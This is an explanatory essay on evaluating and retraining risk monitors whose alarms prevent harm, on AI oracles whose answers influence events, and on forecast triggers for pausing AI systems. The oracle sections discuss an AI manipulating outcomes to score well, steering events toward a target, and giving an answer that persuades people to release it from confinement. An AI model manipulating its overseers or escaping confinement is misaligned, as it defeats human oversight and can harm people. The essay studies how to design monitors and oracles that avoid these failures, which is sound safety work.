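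## Judging and retraining a monitor whose alarms prevent harm

Overseers usually judge a monitor by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, and developers make the same comparison when they retrain it. But if alarms lead to successful interventions, the most dangerous cases will look safe in the records, even when the monitor is honest and correctly forecasts the risk without intervention.

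Suppose a monitor assesses 1,000 AI systems. It flags 100 of them, which have an untreated risk of 40%, and the overseer pauses them all. The other 900 have a risk of 2% and keep running. As before, a pause removes 95% of the risk.

| | Systems | Harms without any pauses | Harms that occur | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and paused | 100 | 40 | 2 | 2% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 18 | 18 | 2% |

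The pauses prevent 38 harms on average. But flagged systems cause harm at the same rate as the others, so the monitor looks useless. Of its 100 alarms, 98 look false, and it seems to have missed 18 of the 20 harms that still occur.

If the developers retrain the monitor on these outcomes, it will forecast 2% for both kinds of system and stop flagging any. The next 100 dangerous systems will then cause about 40 harms. Retraining again will bring the alarms back. If this cycle continues, dangerous systems will cause an average of 21 harms per 100, compared with 2 if the alarms had stayed on.

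### Evidence from hospitals

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where doctors often use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success".

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital. A risk score detects the danger, doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can appear to perform worse once interventions have changed the outcomes. A hospital might therefore reject the better method.

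Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US institutions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results:

- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. (Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.)
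- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury.
- When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains how one model can interfere with another. Doctors who prevent a complication such as sepsis also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the relationship between patients' symptoms and their risk of dying. Similarly, an overseer with several monitors could spoil one monitor's training data by acting on another's alarms. The size of the performance losses in the study depends on how it simulated doctors' responses, so the figures are a rough guide to what would happen in a real hospital.

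### Alarms that come after the response

Records can also make a monitor look better than it is. For example, doctors often start treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the patient meets the formal definition. A model given their orders for tests and antibiotics can then "predict" what they already suspect.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It studied a widely used model, made by the software company Epic, that updates each patient's score every 20 minutes. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

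| Forecasts counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Once Kamran and colleagues excluded forecasts made after those signs, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the drop may be because the model had little data early in a hospital stay. The figures could also understate the model's value, because an alarm counts as false if doctors treated the patient in time to prevent sepsis.

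*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A forecast can therefore come hours before the patient meets that definition and still be too late to help.

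The second version of Epic's sepsis model seems much better. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at four sites when judged against the time clinicians recognised sepsis. In the cases it caught, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. An overseer can run the same kind of test by counting only the forecasts a monitor made before anyone began to respond.

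### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A model can also keep its accuracy while making people worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, then treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

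Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, with these survival rates:

| Tumour | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude the model was working well.

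A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new forecast will be a correct 20%, and the hospital will keep withholding a treatment that would double these patients' chances. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates the same process with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, the hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, and the patient dies. Retraining then lowers the model's forecasts for similar patients.

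Good calibration after deployment therefore doesn't prove that a model helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to outcomes. If the same forecast matches the outcomes under both the old policy and the new one, those outcomes must be equal. So either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. In the example with 1,000 AI systems, the benefit of the pauses is exactly the 38-point gap between the 40% forecast for flagged systems and their recorded rate of 2%.

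A fall in the AUC is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the overseer did before. In that example, if the overseer previously paused nothing, the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.50 and the number of harms falls from 58 to 20. If the overseer previously paused all 1,000 systems, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50, but harms rise from about 3 to 20. The records after deployment are identical either way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a table for working out which has happened, though it assumes that there are only two groups of cases, that the earlier policy treated everyone alike and that the mix of cases hasn't changed.

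Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues note in a 2023 preprint that US and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance. The researchers recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

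### Withholding some alarms at random

A trial shows whether a monitor helps, but developers also need data to retrain it. One source is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of cases for which the monitor gives no forecast. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the hold-out set would receive the usual care without a score. Some would not get aspirin that the score would have prompted, but developers could use the whole group's outcomes to see how risk had changed since they built the score.

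In the example with AI systems, suppose the overseer withholds the alarm for 10 of the 100 dangerous systems and leaves them running. This causes 3.8 additional harms on average. Ten cases give only a rough estimate of the 40% risk, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, but they are enough to show that the monitor isn't useless. The chance of at least two harms among the ten is 95% if the risk is 40%, but less than 2% if the risk is 2%.

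Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a hold-out set, because the alternatives spread the losses from inaccurate forecasts over the whole population. In the example, repeated retraining without a hold-out set causes an average of 19 additional harms per 100 dangerous systems, which supports their argument. They also prove that, with a well-chosen hold-out size, the total loss can be kept proportional to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. With 1,000 times as many cases, the total loss is about 100 times as large, so the average loss per case falls by about 90%.

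The people in the hold-out set still bear a burden mainly for the benefit of others. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice in terms of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Autonomy may be especially hard to protect when the overseer is testing alarms about AI systems, because the people at risk may have no dealings with the company and no way to opt out.

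A hold-out set also measures the risk without the alarm, which can differ from the untreated risk. If inspectors would have found and paused half of the dangerous systems on their own, harm would follow in 21% of the hold-out cases, not 40%. The 21% figure is right for judging what the monitor adds, but too low for a trigger based on untreated risk.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against saving money by using cases in which an overseer saw a high score and did nothing. An overseer who ignores an alarm probably has another reason to think the system is safe, so those systems tend to be less dangerous than others with high scores.

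### Comparing cases near the threshold

If a trigger has a sharp cut-off, the overseer can compare paused and unpaused systems without deliberately withholding any pauses. Suppose the threshold is a 10% forecast risk of harm if the system is not paused. Systems at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost equally dangerous, but the overseer pauses only those at 10.1%. If there are 200 systems just below the threshold and 200 just above it, about 20 of the first group will cause harm and only one of the second. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The jump in graduation rates at Wisconsin's cut-off for predicted risk is evidence of this kind.

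The comparison adds no risk, but it measures the effect of a pause only for systems close to the threshold. It can't show whether systems with a forecast of 40% have a 40% risk. It would be impossible in the table of 1,000 systems, where every system has a risk of either 2% or 40%, so none is close to the 10% threshold. It also fails if companies can nudge their forecasts just below 10%, because the systems on either side of the threshold are then no longer alike.

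### Recording interventions and keeping old data

If developers know which systems the overseer paused and how much risk a pause removes, they can correct the records. For example, if a pause removes 95% of the risk and the recorded rate of harm among paused systems is 2%, the risk without the pause would have been 2%/0.05, or 40%.

This calculation is very sensitive to errors in the assumed effect of a pause. Chance matters even more, because two harms in 100 cases are consistent with a treated risk of about 0.2% to 7%. Dividing by 0.05 gives an untreated risk of 5% to more than 100%. The estimate of how well pauses work must also come from another source, since an overseer who always follows the trigger never leaves a flagged system running for comparison.

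Keeping records of interventions is still worthwhile. Hospitals often have no record that a score influenced a patient's treatment, and Vaid and colleagues urge them to start tracking this. *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that developers should find out why a model has become miscalibrated before adjusting it. If few harms follow the alarms, the monitor may have been wrong, the systems may have become safer, or the pauses may have worked. The developers should lower the monitor's forecasts only in the first two cases.

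Developers could instead train the monitor only on data from before its deployment, which it can't have influenced, but these data go out of date. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares a fixed model with regularly retrained ones. The fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its calibration error almost quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838 and calibration improved. Retraining probably worked well there because forecasting that a child will need admission does little to prevent the admission.

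Mixing old and new data only delays the problem. Suppose the developers start with outcomes for 100 dangerous systems from before deployment, then add outcomes for 100 paused systems each month. The average recorded risk falls to 21%, 14.7%, 11.5% and then 9.6%, so the alarms stop after four months.

Liley and colleagues suggest keeping the old monitor in use and adding a new one. The overseer acts on the old monitor's alarms first, and the new monitor forecasts only the risk that remains. With the table's data, the new monitor would correctly forecast a remaining risk of 2% in both groups, and the old alarms would continue to prevent the 38 harms. But each new monitor adds interventions, and Liley and colleagues note that the total cost may grow without limit. The old monitor may also become outdated.

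### Outcomes that arrive before the response

Some outcomes occur too soon for the intervention to affect them. Short-range Covid-19 forecasts relied on this, and an overseer could likewise judge a monitor by the harm that occurs between an alarm and the pause. Suppose a pause takes one day to arrange and the risk is spread evenly over a 30-day month. On that first day, about 1.7% of flagged systems cause harm, compared with 0.07% of the others. The overseer can see that the monitor's warnings are right, because flagged systems cause harm about 25 times as often.

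This method adds no risk, because no system runs longer than it otherwise would have. But it is slow, since the 100 flagged systems would produce fewer than two harms in their first day, and it would take about ten such batches to observe 17. It also misses dangers that take weeks to develop. Less serious events, such as failed safety tests and near misses, are more common, so counting them would produce a result sooner, provided they indicate the harm the overseer cares about.

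### When the harm is rare or catastrophic

Suppose instead that flagged systems have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the overseer withholds alarms for 100 of them, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens and the overseer learns very little, and a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. The overseer would have to leave 3,000 flagged systems running to expect even three catastrophes. A hold-out set is therefore unusable for such harms, though it may still be reasonable for frequent, minor ones.

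Comparing cases near the threshold adds no danger but needs just as many cases. Correcting for recorded interventions also fails if no catastrophe has occurred, because zero divided by 0.05 is still zero. Data from before deployment don't help either if the catastrophe has never happened.

Developers can still use records of interventions to distinguish systems that ran safely from those that the overseer paused. They then know not to treat a month without harm after a pause as evidence that the alarm was false, and they can keep old alarms in force when they add a new monitor. The overseer has to get new evidence mostly from early warning signs, such as near misses before a pause or dangerous behaviour by a copy of the paused system in a sealed test environment. These signs can show that a monitor is flagging the right systems, but the overseer must still estimate how often they would lead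 to a catastrophe, with few or no catastrophes to check the estimate against.

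## AI oracles whose answers influence events

When harm is rare or catastrophic, an overseer has few outcomes to check a monitor against, so it matters a lot how the monitor arrives at its answers. A long-standing proposal is to use an oracle, an AI system built only to answer questions. An oracle seems safer than an AI system that acts on its own because it can't copy itself to another computer or move money, but it still influences events because people act on its answers.

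### Scoring well by making the world predictable

Developers would probably train an oracle for accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues note that large language models are usually trained with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. This score has the same weakness as the Brier score when answers affect outcomes. In the earlier example of a system with an 8% untreated risk, an honest answer has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.279, while a false alarm of 10% has an expected loss of 0.114.

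An oracle that answers many kinds of question has more ways to influence events. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices and makes either prediction accurate. Rubi and Johannes worry that the oracle would choose the prediction that leads to the more predictable future. Hudson gives the worst case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

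It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce an oracle that behaves like this. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer changed the outcome, so they fit an oracle that ignores its influence just as well as one that exploits it. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that ignores its influence "consequence-blind". They think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. They find it more plausible that an oracle would learn to treat each question separately, without giving a bad answer now to make later questions easier. Such an oracle could still exploit the influence of a single answer.

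Predictions can also become more accurate by influencing people when the predictor has no incentive to manipulate them. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and learned after each one what an AI system had predicted. The system's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour shifted. A developer who tested several oracles and kept the most accurate one might therefore accidentally select for influence.

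### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle that earns nothing from the answers people read. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it from confinement. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The overseer asks about a quantity, F, that an automatic system can measure later.
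2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and the automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers can earn a reward, and an erased answer influences nobody. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value of F to expect if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it.

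In the running example, F is 1 if the system causes harm and 0 otherwise. If the overseer leaves the system running after an erasure, the best answer is the untreated risk, 40%. As with a conditional forecast, pausing the system doesn't make this answer wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for the ones people read.

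This design leaves some warnings unread. If the overseer erases 1% of answers, the risk from systems like the one in the example rises from 2% to 2.38%, the same increase as from leaving 1% of them running in a random test. If the harm is catastrophic, even one unread warning could be unacceptable.

This drawback is hard to avoid. Suppose the overseer pauses the system whenever an answer is missing. Harm then follows only 2% of erasures, so the oracle's best answer is 2%. An overseer who reads that answer leaves the system running, even though the risk of harm is then 40%. Asking a second oracle after an erasure causes the same problem, because its warning would lead to a pause and the first oracle's answer would account for that pause. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again.

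*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. It notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove self-negating. With this variant, people can read every real warning, but the answer depends on the system's model of what would happen without a warning, and there are no real erased cases to test that model against.

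Real erasures can also leak information. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, so operators may ask an erased question again in different words. An answer to a related question could also reveal much of the same information. Other oracles create a similar problem, and Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, observe that if someone can build an oracle, other people probably can too. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own answer, but takes into account that people will see the other's. The only stable outcome is for both to give a self-consistent forecast, which the design was meant to avoid.

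Suppose an overseer consults two counterfactual oracles, each of which predicts the risk if its own answer is erased, and pauses the system if either answer is 10% or more. One oracle can answer 40% and the other 2%, and both will be right. If the overseer erases the 40% answer, it sees only the 2% and leaves the system running, so the risk is 40%. If it erases the 2% answer, it sees the 40% and pauses the system, so the risk is 2%. Erasing both answers at the same time would solve the problem, but competing companies would have to coordinate to do so.

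Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. People always read its answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Warnings often don't meet this condition. Suppose a system has an 80% risk of causing harm if nobody intervenes, and the oracle is rewarded for correctly answering "harm" or "no harm". If it answers "harm", people pause the system, and the answer is right only 4% of the time. If it answers "no harm", the system keeps running and the answer is right 20% of the time, so the oracle answers "no harm" despite the high risk.

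### A world the reader is not in

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions, in which an oracle is asked to predict what would happen if nobody learned its answer. People consult oracles in order to act on the answers, so Heitzig argues that an answer should describe what will happen after they have read it.

This is a good objection for an investor in one of the fictional companies, who should expect 7.8 after reading a forecast of 6. It is weak for a trigger, because the 10% threshold should apply to the untreated risk, which is the risk in the counterfactual world the overseer is trying to avoid.

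The objection is stronger when the overseer wants to know what a pause would achieve. If the risk without a pause is 40%, a counterfactual oracle answers 40% whether a pause would cut the risk to 2% or only to 38%. To learn the risk with a pause in the same way, the overseer would need to ask a separate question and always pause the system when the answer to that question was erased.

### Training that takes no account of effects

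Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid the incentive to manipulate without hiding any answers. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts, such as direct measurements, from people's claims. This is meant to teach the Predictor what is true, and not just what people tend to say.

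The Predictor is trained to give the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a fixed set of data and a prior. No part of the training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out keeping the version that proved most accurate after people began using it. Developers may add effects they later observe to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

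The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an action imposed from outside, which the word "do" marks as before. An answer q to a question about harm is self-consistent if

q = Q(harm | do(answer = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. Some questions have several self-consistent answers, which gives a system with goals of its own room to steer events without ever being wrong. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the oracle announces any probability of an upward move between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. An oracle with a target could announce 75% whenever the number was too low and 25% whenever it was too high.

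Bengio and colleagues want training to treat equally likely futures alike. In this example, a Predictor with that property would have to treat each number and its negative alike, so it couldn't favour a target on one side of zero. They acknowledge that it could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own negative.

The Predictor doesn't choose which answer to release. That is the job of the Scaffold, separate code that must follow explicit criteria people can audit. For example, it may choose the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to compare releasing the answer with withholding it:

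excess = logit(risk if released) − logit(risk if withheld)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and a negative excess counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess reaches a set threshold. An answer that would raise the risk from 2% to 3% has an excess of 0.42, and one that would raise it from 2% to 40% has 3.49.

### When no answer is self-consistent

Under the hard trigger, no single forecast is self-consistent if the untreated risk is 10% or more. For such questions, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold release an answer that approximately minimises the residual, which is the amount by which the answer misses the self-consistency condition.

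To apply this fallback to the running example, suppose the residual is the absolute difference between the answer and the risk that follows it. Only two answers can then be best. An answer just under 10% leaves the system running and is r − 10 percentage points below the untreated risk, r. An answer of exactly 10% causes a pause and is 10 − 0.05r points above the treated risk.

| Untreated risk | Residual just under 10% | Residual at 10% | Result |
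|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 points | 9.4 points | No pause |
| 15% | 5 points | 9.25 points | No pause |
| 25% | 15 points | 8.75 points | Pause |
| 40% | 30 points | 8 points | Pause |

The residuals are equal when r is 20/1.05, or about 19%. For untreated risks from 10% to about 19%, the Scaffold would therefore release an answer just under 10%, and the overseer would not pause systems that the trigger is meant to catch. If the Scaffold measured the residual in log-odds, as the guardrail does, the range without a pause would extend to about 39%.

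Whether the guardrail would prevent this depends on what the overseer does when it gets no answer. If the overseer keeps the system running, a 15% risk stays at 15% whether or not the Scaffold releases the answer, so the excess is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through. If the overseer pauses the system, withholding the answer cuts the risk to 0.75%. The excess is then 3.15, and a guardrail with a lower threshold would withhold the answer.

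But such a guardrail would probably withhold too much. For a system with an 8% untreated risk, the correct answer of 8% has an excess of 3.08, and even for a system with a 1% risk the excess is 3.01. A pause cuts the odds of harm about twentyfold in every case, so a guardrail with a threshold of 3 or less would lead to a pause for every system. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis.

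Audited criteria would work better. The Scaffold could release a self-consistent answer whenever one exists and otherwise choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm. It would then report 8% for the system with an 8% risk, and for the system with a 15% risk it would choose an answer that causes a pause. The overseer would take the right action but still wouldn't learn the untreated risk of the more dangerous system.

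The overseer could avoid the fallback by asking what the risk would be if the system kept running. That question has exactly one self-consistent answer, as long as the answer affects the risk only by causing a pause.

### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They judge this increase by the ideal probabilities that the Predictor is trained to approximate. The bound is

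probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a short sum over the groups, so the strength of the result depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is only an illustration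 and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. For C, they argue that there is no reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors if it ignores the effects of answers.

Researchers cannot calculate either quantity directly in practice. They could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The safety argument also depends on a perfectly trained Predictor being safe behind the guardrail, which the theorem does not establish. Many answers that each raise the risk slightly could together raise it a lot.

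Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse and adversarial questions
- data or priors that someone has chosen in order to steer the answers
- AI agents built on top of the Predictor
- interactions between several Predictors

These limits matter a great deal for a safety trigger. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to harms that need many errors or very large ones, but one small error can make a trigger fail. A forecast of 9% for a system with an 11% risk is enough to prevent a pause, and the error could easily be an ordinary forecasting mistake.

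### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence events and tries to remove its freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. A Scaffold that selects the least harmful answer still makes a choice. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule.

Write f(C) for the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. Readers may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so Heitzig requires it to remain correct however they do this:

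C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from someone acting on any of its subsets, including the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem on ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists. To build it, you start with the probability that follows a refusal, work out what would happen if the oracle announced that number, add the result, and repeat for every subset of the growing set. Sometimes the process never ends, and you also have to add the values it approaches.

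Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, so her chances rise or fall with the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-consistent, meaning that the chance of success would match the forecast once it was announced. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance of success is 40%. Announcing 40% discourages people and lowers the chance to about 31%, and repeatedly revising the forecast to match the new chance brings it down towards 10%.

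The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the process starts below the tipping point at 80%. Heitzig also describes a version that starts with all the self-consistent forecasts. This version produces the range from 10% to 90%, which treats the possible futures equally but gives the founder very little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

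For questions like the founder's, Heitzig proves that if the answer has to be an interval, it runs from the probability after a refusal to the self-consistent forecast that repeated announcements would reach. But the theorem assumes that a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and safety warnings are supposed to do exactly that. What the oracle would report in the running example therefore has to come from the general construction:

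1. If the oracle refuses to answer, the system keeps running, so 40% joins the set.
2. If the oracle announces 40%, the overseer pauses the system, so 2% joins the set.
3. If the oracle announces 2%, the system keeps running and the risk is 40%. If it announces both numbers, the risk is one or the other, depending on how the overseer responds. Nothing new joins the set.

The set-valued oracle reports 2% and 40%, the risks with and without a pause. This answer is correct, although no single number would be, and it amounts to a conditional forecast that doesn't specify which risk goes with which action. An overseer who knows that pauses reduce risk can work that out and apply the 10% threshold to the higher number. For a system whose risk without a pause is 8%, the oracle would report only 8%, and the system would keep running. Heitzig suggests a similar rule for Scientist AI's guardrail, which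 could base its decision on the highest probability of harm in a set.

With the gradual trigger, a forecast of 13.8% is self-consistent for a system with an untreated risk of 40%, but the interval version of Heitzig's oracle reports a range from 2% to 40%. This assumes that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those that its individual numbers would cause. The single number is more informative about how much harm to expect, but the interval is more useful to an overseer deciding whether to pause, because its upper end is the untreated risk.

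Calculating any of these sets requires knowing how people would respond to every possible answer, including answers the oracle never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since outcomes test only the answer the oracle announces. If the overseer always pauses after seeing 2% and 40%, the 40% goes untested, as it does in a conditional forecast.

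## Forecasts as triggers for pausing AI systems

Decisions to hold back an AI system now depend mostly on its measured capabilities and its developer's judgement. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes basing them on forecasts instead. Abaluck argues that measured capabilities can be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring.

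### Evaluators with inside access

Under the proposal, a government or outside agency would build several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models. The evaluators could read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would forecast specific disasters up to 12 months ahead, assuming current and planned development continues. If the forecast risk passed a threshold, the companies would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. The pause would end once the forecast risk from resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

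The regulator is therefore the overseer, the evaluators are its risk monitors, and the trigger depends on the untreated risk. Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, and specifies five parts:

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
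| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work, but considers immediate action necessary if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%. Abaluck suggests that the regulator might use the largest risk as a single headline figure for several dangers. That could badly understate the total risk. Ten independent dangers of 5% each have a 40% chance of producing at least one disaster, but the headline figure would be 5%.

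### Whether the condition removes the circularity

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so he rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A forecaster therefore has to state which choices the forecast assumes. Abaluck does this, so a pause doesn't contradict a forecast of 40% "if development continues".

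The wording of the condition matters, though. In the GPT-7 example, the condition requires OpenAI to release the model by June 2028, but not to keep it available until the deadline a year later. Suppose the risk is 40% if the model stays available, spread evenly over the year, and the regulator withdraws it after two months whenever the forecast is 10% or more. If the evaluators forecast 40%, the regulator withdraws the model and the true risk is 6.7%. If they forecast 6.7%, the model stays available and the true risk is 40%. Either forecast makes itself wrong, which is the original problem, so the condition needs an extra clause, such as "and keeps it available until 1 June 2029".

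The condition can also mislead because it isn't causal. If OpenAI would omit the safeguards only after tests showed that GPT-7 was harmless, the forecast could be low even though omitting them from a dangerous model would be disastrous.

Even if a forecast is worded perfectly, nobody can check it once it triggers a pause, because it predicts what would happen if development continued. The rule for ending the pause makes this worse. If evaluators underestimate the risk of resuming, development restarts and events may reveal the mistake, but if they overestimate it, the pause continues and no evidence against their estimate ever appears.

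Requiring the forecast to stay low for a fixed period gives some protection against random error. Suppose the true risk of resuming is 12%, the pause can end only when the forecast is below 10%, and each weekly forecast has an independent error of about two percentage points (one standard deviation). In half a year, at least one forecast is almost certain to fall below 10% by chance, but the probability that four in a row do is only about 1%. Real errors would probably persist from week to week, because the same evaluators would be reading much the same records, so a longer waiting period would help much less.

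### How well AI models forecast

Abaluck's evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. By mid-2026, the best AI models appeared to match the median member of the public but were still less accurate than superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). Abaluck would therefore supplement the evaluators with less frequent human forecasts until the models are as accurate as superforecasters.

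The comparison with people is indirect because ForecastBench's human forecasts all come from one set of questions in July 2024. Abaluck had to link the two periods through a pair of older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose Brier scores differed by a steady 0.015. The improvement in the best models since 2024 is statistically significant (p = 0.013), and much stronger models have come out since Abaluck's analysis, so the gap with superforecasters may already have narrowed.

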